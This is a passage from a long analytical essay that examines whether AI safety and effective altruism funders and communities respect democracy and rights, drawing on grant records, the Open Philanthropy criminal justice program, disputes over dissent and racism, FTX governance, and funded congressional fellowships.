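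Safety researchers who engage with ethics have written more about public oversight than their counterparts in ethics. The need for overseers who know enough and have real power to enforce their decisions is a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. It also appears in seven of the 26 ethics papers that confront AI safety. These numbers are very small, but some of the safety researchers want auditing standards that AI companies do not control.

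## What the funders pay for

Unlike survey answers, grants require donors to choose between causes, because money spent on malaria nets cannot also pay a civil-rights lawyer. Grant records show which causes donors preferred, so they mostly help test the weakest version of the claim, which is about priorities.

### The AI safety donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives more to AI safety than all other donors combined. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Alexander Berger, who runs it, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its grants for technical AI safety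 research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Those figures for technical research leave out AI policy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, has wider estimates:

| Donor | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
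| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Many of these numbers are the compiler's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because donors give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the money the bulletin counts for 2025. The forecast of $1 billion for 2026 is hard to reconcile with Berger's warning in the March letter that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

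Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the bulletin, he wants to restrict AI through liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, speed limits, off-switches and "veto committees". A consumer lawyer would recognise the first three as ordinary tools of the rule of law, but whether a veto committee is democratic depends on who appoints it.

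The Future of Life Institute is unusual in the field because it has a fortune of its own. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that it sold for about $665 million. It spends the money on its own campaigns as well as grants, and it can disagree with Coefficient Giving without worrying about next year's budget.

### The public-interest donors

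In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Packard, announced a joint effort on AI alongside Vice President Kamala Harris. Their first aim was to ensure that AI "protects democracy and the rights and freedoms of all people". According to Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), they were contributing more than $200 million in total. But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the $200 million as money the foundations have already invested in the field, so perhaps not all of it was new.

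In October 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a larger commitment, a five-year programme by ten foundations that averages $100 million a year. Six of the ten had also joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums would probably count some money twice. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, noted that no foundation had disclosed its own share.

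The foundations will distribute most of this money through their separate programmes, but some goes into a common pool. In May 2026 Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported the pool's first awards. Named organisations received $8 million of the $18 million, and the other $10 million was to be awarded through an open call. The AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity and Gebru's research institute each received $500,000. The largest grant, $3 million, pays for meetings in public libraries about how communities can influence the way AI is built and used. Other grants support journalism, advice to colleges on adopting AI, and a project on how people remember through art and technology. Much of the list is not directly about elections, courts or legal rights.

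European groups have much less money. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports a total of €13.6 million in grants since 2020, across 27 countries. In 2023 the fund surveyed its grantees and interviewed foundations for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). Most of the foundations said their work was about "democracy", but few had an AI programme. The grantees were mostly small and short of money, and many expected to cut back or stop their AI work if the fund's grants ended.

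The safety donors spend several times as much on AI as the public-interest donors do, but AI is only a small part of those foundations' work. Ford has an endowment of $16 billion and has worked on democracy and injustice for decades, so its AI grants are a poor measure of its commitment to either.

### Open Philanthropy and criminal justice

The most instructive grants are for criminal justice reform, not AI. In 2015 Open Philanthropy hired Chloe Cockburn, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead its work on reducing imprisonment in the United States. Her programme gave $10 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, $2.5 million to the civil-rights group Color of Change, and $2.25 million to a national council of women and girls who are or have been in prison. Longterm Wiki's *Forward Justice — Criminal Justice Reform Advocacy and Organizing (2021)* records a grant of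 $150,000 for work in North Carolina that included organising former prisoners who had just regained the vote.

Robinson and Berger (2021) announced in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* that the programme would leave Open Philanthropy after six years and more than $130 million in grants. Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman would continue the work at a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million from Open Philanthropy for its first three and a half years. Open Philanthropy later put the launch grant at $52 million. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) put the total since 2013, including the launch grant, at almost $200 million.

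The reasons for the split go back to Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which Berger wrote in 2019. Open Philanthropy had been comparing its American grants with a simple alternative, which was to give cash to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly:

1. The average income in the United States was about $34,000 a year, and the average recipient of GiveDirectly's cash had about $290.
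2. Suppose that doubling a person's income does the same amount of good however rich they are.
3. Then $34,000 can double one American's income for a year or, after overheads of about 10%, the incomes of about 106 recipients.
4. A grant that benefits Americans should therefore produce at least $100 of benefit for every dollar spent. Staff called this the "100x bar".

To apply the bar to prisons, Open Philanthropy valued each year of imprisonment avoided at $50,000, or $100,000 for a year in a local jail. It would pay at most a hundredth of these values, or $500 for a prison year, before deductions for uncertainty and for credit due to others. A $1 million grant therefore had to prevent a total of at least 2,000 years in prison.

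By 2019 GiveWell had found charities that looked 5 to 15 times as good as giving cash and still needed money, so Berger suggested raising the bar to nearer 1,000x. At that level, the same $1 million would have to prevent 20,000 years of imprisonment, or one year for every $50. Staff had made rough estimates for 33 of their larger grants in American policy and in science. All 33 passed the old bar but only eight passed the new one, and one malaria project accounted for more than half the money in those eight. Berger thought even these estimates were too favorable, because grantmakers usually made them for grants they already wanted to make.

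Robinson and Berger gave the same comparison as their reason for letting the programme go. They planned to spend more on saving and improving lives abroad, for example with bednets in Africa and work on air pollution in South Asia. So the decision did not shift money from helping prisoners to AI safety.

There is a good case from this history that Open Philanthropy cares about rights. It spent about as much on this one cause as ten public-interest foundations together announced for AI in 2023, and much of the money went to organisations led by people who had been in prison. It also kept funding the programme after its own calculations no longer favoured it. Its staff have put the budget at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, so, counting the launch grant, roughly half the total came after Berger's 2019 estimates. Robinson and Berger still called the cause important and underfunded,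 praised the team, and urged other donors to support it.

The same history shows that the support was conditional. Open Philanthropy left because malaria nets did more good per dollar, not because American sentencing had become just or the grantees had failed. Its formula also gave a year in prison the same value whether or not the prisoner had received a fair trial, so it counted the suffering of imprisonment but not the injustice. A civil-rights lawyer would say that Americans owe something particular to people whom their own government locks up. Berger acknowledged that many people believe in stronger duties to fellow citizens, but wrote that Open Philanthropy had "historically been skeptical" of such views. His March 2026 letter listed the achievements that made him proudest, which covered global health, a malaria vaccine, housing, AI safety and farm animal welfare, but not prisons.

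Sempere, by contrast, criticised the programme for lasting too long. He estimated that a quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year of life in full health, cost about $8,160 through systemic prison reform and $245 through malaria nets. His model is crude. It leaves out what prisons cost taxpayers and whether released prisoners commit more crimes, and his range for prison reform ran from $1,300 to $290,000. But he was right to ask why funders who compare causes by cost-effectiveness had supported prison reform at all.

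Sempere's possible explanations included a wish to learn about a new field, a wish to make a list of causes that included rogue AI "look less weird", and the progressive politics of Moskovitz and Tuna. He could not tell which was right. If the donors wanted to look normal, they were using prisoners' rights for their own purposes. If they cared about injustice whatever the calculations showed, the programme is evidence of a core commitment, and Sempere's complaint is that this commitment interfered with the calculations.

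Donors outside effective altruism drop causes too. In January 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2021), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced $450 million for criminal justice and immigration reform, largely through two independent organisations. It later fulfilled those commitments and wound down its funding of social advocacy to concentrate on science, education and its local communities. Open Philanthropy differed in publishing a calculation, which makes its reasons easier to criticise than those of a foundation that only announces a new strategy.

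The case proves that prison reform was not a permanent priority for Open Philanthropy. But ending a grant violates nobody's rights, so the case doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy treats rights as limits on what it may do.

### Grants that cross the divide

Safety donors pay for some work on democracy, although the grants that mention it can be very small. Longterm Wiki's *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop* records a $26,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in October 2023. The workshop brought together alignment researchers and experts in social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, to discuss alignment and "AI as a tool for democracy".

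Some funders also support work to prevent the concentration of power. Forethought, which produced the research on AI-enabled coups, reports in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both endorsed the organisation and recommend it to donors. Macroscopic lists "reason & democracy" among the causes it funds. The Future of Life Institute has offered up to $4 million for projects against AI-driven concentration of power, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had "freedom" and "fairness" tracks in addition to its main one.

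When Coefficient Giving invited proposals on AI governance, it excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", according to a copy of the call on Granted AI. A plan to stop a general from seizing power with an army of robots would qualify, but a plan to help disabled people appeal when software cuts their benefits almost certainly would not, although it concerns the rule of law just as directly. These donors therefore tend to fund work on democracy and rights when losing them would be a catastrophe, and much less when the loss affects a few thousand people at a time.

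Public-interest donors have a matching gap. Humanity AI lists "security" among its five priorities, but its examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. In 2023 an Omidyar executive spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", but none of the five aims the foundations adopted mentions losing control of AI. The closest to an exception among the first pooled grants may be $500,000 for the Council on Foreign Relations to study AI issues facing the United States and the world.

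These foundations are not indifferent to catastrophe in general. MacArthur was for many years among the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, and when it decided in 2021 to leave the field, nobody concluded that its trustees had stopped caring about nuclear war. It would be absurd to infer that Ford does not value human survival because it makes few grants for it, and critics have no better grounds for inferring that safety donors do not value democracy because they make few democracy grants. Both gaps are better explained by what each group of donors expects AI to do, as one interviewee in the Packard study suggested when complaining of a "missing middle".

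### Peter Thiel's early money

Critics who look for hostility to democracy in the origins of AI safety often point to Peter Thiel, the early lead donor to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and he became its first investor. In a 2009 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He hoped people could escape politics altogether in cyberspace, outer space or new settlements on the ocean. His foundation continued to support the Singularity Institute after the essay.

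Thiel's sentence is as clear a rejection of democracy as anyone has found in a safety donor's own words. It meets the standard for the strongest version of the claim about Thiel himself, but it is very weak evidence about the people he funded. A small group with an eccentric cause takes money from whoever offers it, and nothing suggests that Thiel's gifts came with conditions about elections. If accepting his money passed on his politics, the malaria nets that Moskovitz buys with his Facebook fortune would be suspect too, because Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor.

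Thiel has since turned against the field he helped start. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. He fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a tyrannical world government. Civil-liberties lawyers have a similar objection to Bostrom's freedom tags.

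The wider group of donors does not share a common creed either. Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin have all funded AI safety, and they disagree about a great deal, including whom to support in elections.

### Whether foundations answer to anyone

Some political theorists think large foundations are a problem for democracy whatever they fund. Rob Reich of Stanford University set out the argument in his 2018 book *Just Giving*. A company that ignores its customers loses sales, and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees are best placed to notice its mistakes, but they have good reason to keep quiet. American donors also deduct their gifts from their taxable income, so the public gives up tax revenue to support choices it has no part in making.

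Reich thinks a democracy can justify foundations if they do what governments and markets do badly, which is to pay for slow, risky experiments whose results the public can later adopt or reject. Early AI safety funding fits this defence quite well. Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and in 2019 gave $250,000 to a student project that now trains about 100 researchers at a time. The defence weakens when a donor pays people to write or promote AI laws, because the donor is then helping to decide what the public adopts.

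Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a generous gift can put citizens on unequal terms even if it does good. The gift may give the donor control over something citizens should decide together, or the donor may override the recipients' judgment in order to benefit them. Her argument is close to Kolodny's point about being ruled by the wise. Effective altruists usually defend their grants on the grounds that they achieve more than other people's, but Saunders-Hastings could accept that and still object.

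Both arguments apply to Ford and MacArthur as much as to Coefficient Giving. When Humanity AI began, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high "to defer decisions to a handful of companies and leaders within them". But ten foundations with unelected presidents are also a handful. They can reply that they pay for other people to be heard, as with the library meetings. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* similarly offers $1 million in awards for technology that helps people govern themselves. Such grants spread influence, but the foundations still choose who receives them.

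Dependence on a few donors makes the problem worse on both sides. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that one programme officer's uncertain judgment "can virtually dictate the grantee's survival". In Europe, public-interest groups relied heavily on three foundations for basic running costs, and several worried about a change of strategy at one of the three. When the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees, it had to promise confidentiality even from its partner foundations, because the groups feared that speaking openly about their finances would lose them grants. People who need a donor's money may hesitate to criticise the donor, which is also part of the complaint about how effective altruists treat dissent. The risk is greater in AI safety because so much of the money comes from one source.

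### Insular grantmakers and the ownership of the money

In 2025 a critic on the EA Forum looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and could find nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation. Nearly all the staff's experience came from within effective altruism. The critic had spent five years reviewing applications to provide homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Those applications were scored on a published sheet, and everyone could see the scores afterwards. For example, applicants could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Most applicants for AI policy grants, by contrast, faced no formal criteria and could not find out what a funder had expected them to achieve.

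On this account, informal grantmaking does more damage in AI policy than in global health because grantmakers learn so little from the results. If malaria persists where a charity handed out nets, the donor can learn from the failure, but nobody can yet observe whether a policy paper made an AI catastrophe less likely. Without results or written criteria, grantmakers may end up funding people who think as they do.

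The critic was hardly neutral, having also run an AI advocacy group that needed these funders' money. Still, the proposed remedy was modest. Funders would write down and weight their goals, score each application, and explain any decision that departed from the score. This would provide something like the rule of law, with known rules and stated reasons, but it would not give anyone a vote. Public-interest foundations often fall short of this standard too. Many of the European groups said their main obstacle was getting an introduction to funders who accept applications by invitation only.

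Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, went further and proposed that effective altruists make funding decisions collectively within five years, after trying out different methods with small sums. A much-discussed reply argued that the community does not own its donors' money. Moskovitz and Tuna may ask effective altruists for advice without owing them control, and the movement has no membership list to determine who could vote. The reply also argued that experienced staff would choose better than a panel drawn by lot, but it accepted more openness and a greater role for members in EA Funds, which began as a community project.

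Some readers thought this ignored an unspoken bargain. Many people had given up well-paid careers to work on the movement's causes while others earned money to fund them, and one reader argued that this gave the workers a real claim on the funds. Another asked when anyone had agreed to this. Even the first reader wanted to allocate influence according to how much good each person had already done, rather than give everyone an equal vote.

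The reply is right about who owns the money, but Reich objects to that ownership itself, because a private fortune gives its owner public power. His objection would still apply if effective altruists controlled the money collectively, because the rest of the public would have no say. For example, Good Ventures has indicated that it is not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and Open Philanthropy's staff have recommended such projects to other donors instead. A vote among effective altruists, most of whom lean left, might well have reached the same decision.

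## How the communities treat dissent, equality and their own governance

Disputes inside these communities are a more direct test of their values than grant records, because a donor can drop a cause without wronging anyone, while punishing a critic or excusing a colleague's racism does wrong someone. The best-documented disputes concern a paper about democracy, an old email, a conference and the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

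### "Democratising Risk" and its reception

In "Democratising Risk", Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant mix of transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism the "techno-utopian approach". As evidence that few people share it, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism of any kind. They object to letting a small group who share the approach decide which risks everyone else should take, though they don't conclude that the approach itself is false.

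They also fear what governments do in an emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support much of the country's surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war became the reason for letting the president alone order a launch. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Causation may run partly the other way, since a government losing control has more reason to use them. But the study isn't essential to their political argument, which is that officials who can use a flood to justify exceptional powers can use the threat of extinction to justify almost anything.

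Their remedy is to put experts' recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would debate them and decide whether to approve them. They offer three reasons:

- Humanity's future is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument.
- Large and varied groups make better decisions than a few clever people who think alike.
- Voters will block extreme measures because they would bear the cost. Ordinary citizens are very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future.

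Only the shared-project argument would survive proof that experts decide better, so most of Cremer and Kemp's own case for democracy is instrumental.

The claim about varied groups rests partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, people search for the best solution to a problem, and each stops at one they can't improve. The best searchers tend to think alike and stop at the same solution, so a more varied group can find a better one. But everyone in the model agrees on which of two solutions is better. People choosing between a slower, safer future and a faster, riskier one often disagree, so the result supports seeking varied advice about facts more than it supports voting on questions of value.

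One critic on the EA Forum pointed out that the United Nations' climate panel is also an unrepresentative group of experts trying to influence governments, and that majorities have been terribly wrong about slavery and homosexuality. A defender replied that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that several countries already run citizens' assemblies on climate change alongside the panel's work. Another critic on the forum complained that the paper ignored how hard it is to represent future generations, who cannot vote.

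The paper became better known for its authors' account of writing it. In the accompanying post, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. More than 20 people had reviewed the drafts, about half of whom they expected to disagree. Many reviewers were helpful, but some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from Open Philanthropy and others. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

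Funders quickly denied that they would punish critics. One grantmaker wrote that whoever had predicted this "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said he wanted to fund critiques. MacAskill said he was sorry about what the critics had been through and offered to fund more critical work. These replies are good evidence of what funders thought proper, but people may censor themselves even if no donor intends to punish them. One commenter stayed anonymous, explaining that open disagreement would probably end any chance of a job at an effective altruist organisation.

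Others doubted the story, and some readers thought the hostile reviews might have been a reaction to Torres, who later disclosed having co-written an earlier version of the paper. Torres had publicly attacked longtermists in much harsher terms than the paper did, and the EA Forum had banned Torres by the time it came out. Cremer said that she and Kemp had dropped Torres as a co-author partly because effective altruists would have discounted any argument that carried Torres's name. She also said that the reviewers she had described knew nothing about the early draft, which she and Kemp had since rewritten. If the reviewers did not know about it, their hostility was not a reaction to Torres, but outsiders cannot check this because Cremer has refused to name the people she criticised.

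Bostrom, one of the paper's main targets, directed the Oxford institute where Cremer worked. An academic anthology republished the paper in 2024. Nobody suppressed the paper, but its authors had good reason to think publishing it was risky.

### Cremer's reforms and the problem of the electorate

Cremer took up the funders' offer by sending them a list of changes, *EA Structural Reforms*. She was confident enough about some of them to want somebody hired full time to work out the details:

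- Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers.
- A public list of each organisation's funders, and full reporting of grantmakers' conflicts of interest.
- A cut of half, within five years, in each organisation's reliance on effective altruist money.
- Randomly chosen members to review the decisions of an existing grants committee.
- A yearly forum where members vote on their most pressing worries, with a central organisation promising in advance to address the top ones.

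She was less sure about opening organisations to investigative journalists, taking major decisions away from chief executives, and setting up a separately run foundation to investigate the movement. Most of her firmer proposals concern the rule of law more than elections. They would make people with power disclose their interests and explain their decisions, as civil-rights groups demand of police departments.

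Little came of the list at first. Cremer, who comments on the EA Forum as CarlaZoeC, wrote that after meeting MacAskill, she sent him concrete steps for testing decentralised funding. She said he told her he was busy and would pass them to his team, and that she heard nothing more.

Her most ambitious proposal was that grants be decided collectively. Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, wrote in a comment on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* that he had seriously considered the idea but could not see who would vote. He had consulted a former business partner, whose organisation favours choosing decision-makers by lot and who thought that only residents of a place, or the whole world, could form a sound electorate. Anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, so a vote over large sums would attract people who joined to capture the money. Moskovitz noted that outsiders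 had almost taken over the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in San Francisco in 2015. But the Sierra Club's members still elect its national board, so a voluntary movement can tolerate this risk if it has dues and a clear purpose.

Berger objected on principle that if people deserve a say over money because it affects them, control should extend far beyond a self-selected group of effective altruists. Another reader made the same point about malaria nets, saying he had no better claim to decide where they went than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. A philosopher added that the usual arguments for democracy concern states, which coerce their members, whereas nobody has to belong to effective altruism. These replies are strong against members who want votes for themselves, but weaker against Cremer, who argued that outsiders may question people who claim to manage risks on behalf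 of all humanity.

In the same exchange, Moskovitz wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that democracy is intrinsically superior to other forms of governance, though he agreed that it is often the best protection against certain kinds of abuse and coercion. This is direct evidence for the middle version of the claim, from the person whose fortune pays for much of the field. His view is also close to Arneson's. He was discussing how to run a foundation, not whether to obey an elected government, and he also said he would like to share these decisions because he disliked being responsible for them.

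### Nick Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a student, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were "more stupid" than white people. According to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, he added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur. Vice also noted that he had listed among the threats to humanity "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones.

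Bostrom (2023) published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology in which he called the email "idiotic and offensive". He repudiated it and said it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care led to unequal outcomes. But he wrote only that he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and that he would leave the question to others. Many readers thought he should have rejected the idea.

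The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and its forum, responded within days. Its spokesman, Hashim (2023), posted *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, which condemned Bostrom's words as "reckless" and racist and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong site, objected that CEA had made a false claim and pretended to speak for a community it did not represent. One of Bostrom's defenders on the forum argued that nobody should expect him to lie about his view of ambiguous evidence. Habiba Banu wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom’s “Apology for an Old Email”* that she found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard to bear.

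Readers supported both sides. Habryka's objection received 177 points in the forum's weighted voting, and Banu's response received 231, according to an index of posts called EA Forum's *Bostrom apology*. A later post calling on Bostrom to resign as director received 91. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024, and he left. The institute blamed the closure on long-running friction with the philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring in 2020, well before the email became public.

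The email contains a racist claim about ability, but neither it nor the apology calls for unequal rights. A person can believe that groups differ in average ability and still insist that courts and employers treat every individual equally. Civil-rights lawyers have good reason to find this distinction inadequate, because governments used claims of inferiority to justify slavery, segregation and forced sterilisation. A black grant applicant may also reasonably wonder what the reviewers believe. CEA's statement partly addresses this worry, because the movement's central body condemned its most famous philosopher of risk when it would have been easier to say nothing.

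### The Manifest conference

The dispute of June 2024 was about whom to invite to Manifest, a conference run by the prediction-market company Manifold. It took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that belongs to Habryka's organisation, Lightcone. No effective altruist body organised it, but many rationalists and effective altruists attended. The speakers included Richard Hanania, who had written for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym in his twenties and later disowned those articles. A few others were known for writing about race and intelligence or for defending the genetic selection of embryos. The Guardian reported on these speakers and described Lightcone as a group "with racist ties".

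An anonymous attendee wrote on the EA Forum that they had enjoyed much of the conference but were disturbed by the number of such speakers and by some conversations about race. Austin Chen, an organiser, replied that these speakers were a small minority and that he and his colleagues had invited them for other reasons. Other defenders said that listening to someone does not mean agreeing with them. Critics answered that an invitation gives a speaker standing, and that people the speaker has insulted will stay away.

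People can tolerate a view without holding it, so an attendance list is poor evidence of what a conference audience believed. A civil-rights lawyer could debate Hanania on a stage without endorsing anything he says. In the 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, and lost many members over it, but nobody took its lawyers for Nazis. It was defending them against a government that wanted to silence them, however, whereas conference organisers choose their guests, and no right obliges them to choose Hanania. His case also bears on civil rights more directly than Bostrom's does, because his 2023 book calls for repealing much of the American law against discrimination.

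The Manifest conference returned to Lighthaven in 2025. Lightcone told donors in late 2024 that it had lost the support of Good Ventures, formerly one of its main funders. Good Ventures withdrew from several other fields at about the same time, so its decision to stop funding Lightcone is hard to attribute to Manifest.

### FTX and the oversight of donors

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the movement's largest donors and a major donor to politicians. His Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants that year, many for work on AI and other extreme risks.

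The people who gave the money away also oversaw organisations that received it. Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund and MacAskill advised it, and both were trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other projects. *Bad Omens in current EA Governance*, a forum post, complained that donors could not tell these projects shared a board, and that legal trouble at one could spread to the rest. The writer later accepted that the arrangement was meant to share administration, not to control the movement's strategy, but still doubted that it was wise.

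Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues at Bankman-Fried's trading firm had privately warned several of the movement's leaders, years before FTX collapsed, that he was dishonest and reckless. Many of these complaints dated from before FTX existed, so they could not have exposed the theft of its customers' money, which professional investors such as Sequoia Capital also missed. But trustees who had heard that a donor was dishonest could have checked him more carefully before praising him in public. Habryka wrote that he had been intimidated out of sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, and called this one of the worst mistakes of his career.

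Cremer argues that whistleblower protection and open records might have led someone to speak up about FTX, and that a wider group of decision-makers might have included people cautious enough to refuse the money. She does not claim that FTX proved her right. Her argument seems fair, though a vote among members who admired Bankman-Fried would probably have gone in his favour.

In June 2023 MacAskill described effective altruism's power structure in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the money for building the movement. The 17 senior figures he named, including himself, had all worked for Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures. Yet nobody was in charge of the movement as a whole. If something went wrong, he wrote, often no one had been formally responsible for it, or for making sure that someone was. He thought this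 gave effective altruism the worst of both worlds, because it looked like a single organisation but lacked an organisation's clear lines of decision-making. Members also cannot remove people from offices that do not formally exist, which makes accountability difficult.

Several reforms followed. Effective Ventures repaid about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It replaced trustees and began turning its projects into independent organisations, and MacAskill announced that he would leave its British board. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures published only a summary of the findings. In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp (2023) announced that EA Funds would distance itself further from Open Philanthropy, even as Open Philanthropy matched donations to it.

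These changes divided authority without giving members or the public a vote. In January 2023, about ten insiders had asked for much more, including collective funding decisions. Their post, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, adopted many of Cremer's ideas. In December 2025 another member, jenn, argued that the movement had still not finished discussing funding, when many expected Anthropic's newly rich employees to become large donors.

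### Comparison with public-interest organisations

All these cases became known because something went wrong. A critical paper that colleagues received politely and a funder then paid for would rarely prompt a long forum post. Effective altruists and rationalists also argue in public, under their own names or pseudonyms, on sites that keep old discussions. An outsider can therefore read hundreds of comments about Bostrom's apology, whereas a similar dispute at a law charity might leave only a confidential settlement.

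Comments on a forum are also a poor guide to how common a view is. One reader of *Does it matter that some EAs think black people are stupider* objected to the claim that "many" effective altruists believed this. The reader said that without a representative survey, the evidence showed only that some commenters believed it, and several of them had hardly posted before. Racists from elsewhere may have joined the discussion once it became well known.

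Public-interest organisations have had similar troubles. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, dismissed its co-founder Morris Dees in 2019 after staff complained about its treatment of women and minorities. In 2006 a committee of the American Civil Liberties Union's board proposed that directors should not publicly criticise the board or its staff, but dropped the idea after an outcry. No one has counted such episodes in both movements or calculated their rate per thousand staff.

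Formal governance is easier to compare. Members of the NAACP, the oldest large civil-rights organisation in the United States, elect the officers of their local branches. But many other advocacy groups and nearly all large foundations, like CEA, have boards that choose their own successors. Effective altruism is therefore no less democratic in form than much of the movement that criticises it. Its critics have a stronger case against its dependence on one large donor.

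## Lobbying, elections and dealings with the state

Upholding democracy and rights requires greater sacrifices in politics than in a forum dispute. A donor who wants an AI law may get it sooner by hiding the source of his money or by backing a politician with a poor record on voting rights. A company that refuses to help a government watch its citizens may lose that government's business. Donors and companies with roots in the AI safety community have faced choices like these since 2022.

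### Paying for staff in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed them, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

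Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic while lawmakers neglected the biased and intrusive systems already in use.

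Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue any particular policy, select fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries, and other organisations do so too, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so anyone could find out where they worked, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

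The charge of financial self-interest is fairly weak. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. But a donor who isn't seeking profit may still want a law passed, and paying the people who brief senators gives him access that other citizens lack. An Open Philanthropy document from 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. The senators could still ignore or dismiss their fellows, so the funding gave him influence over democratic decisions without bypassing them. Ford would have the same kind of influence if it paid a civil-rights lawyer to help draft a Senate bill on hiring software.

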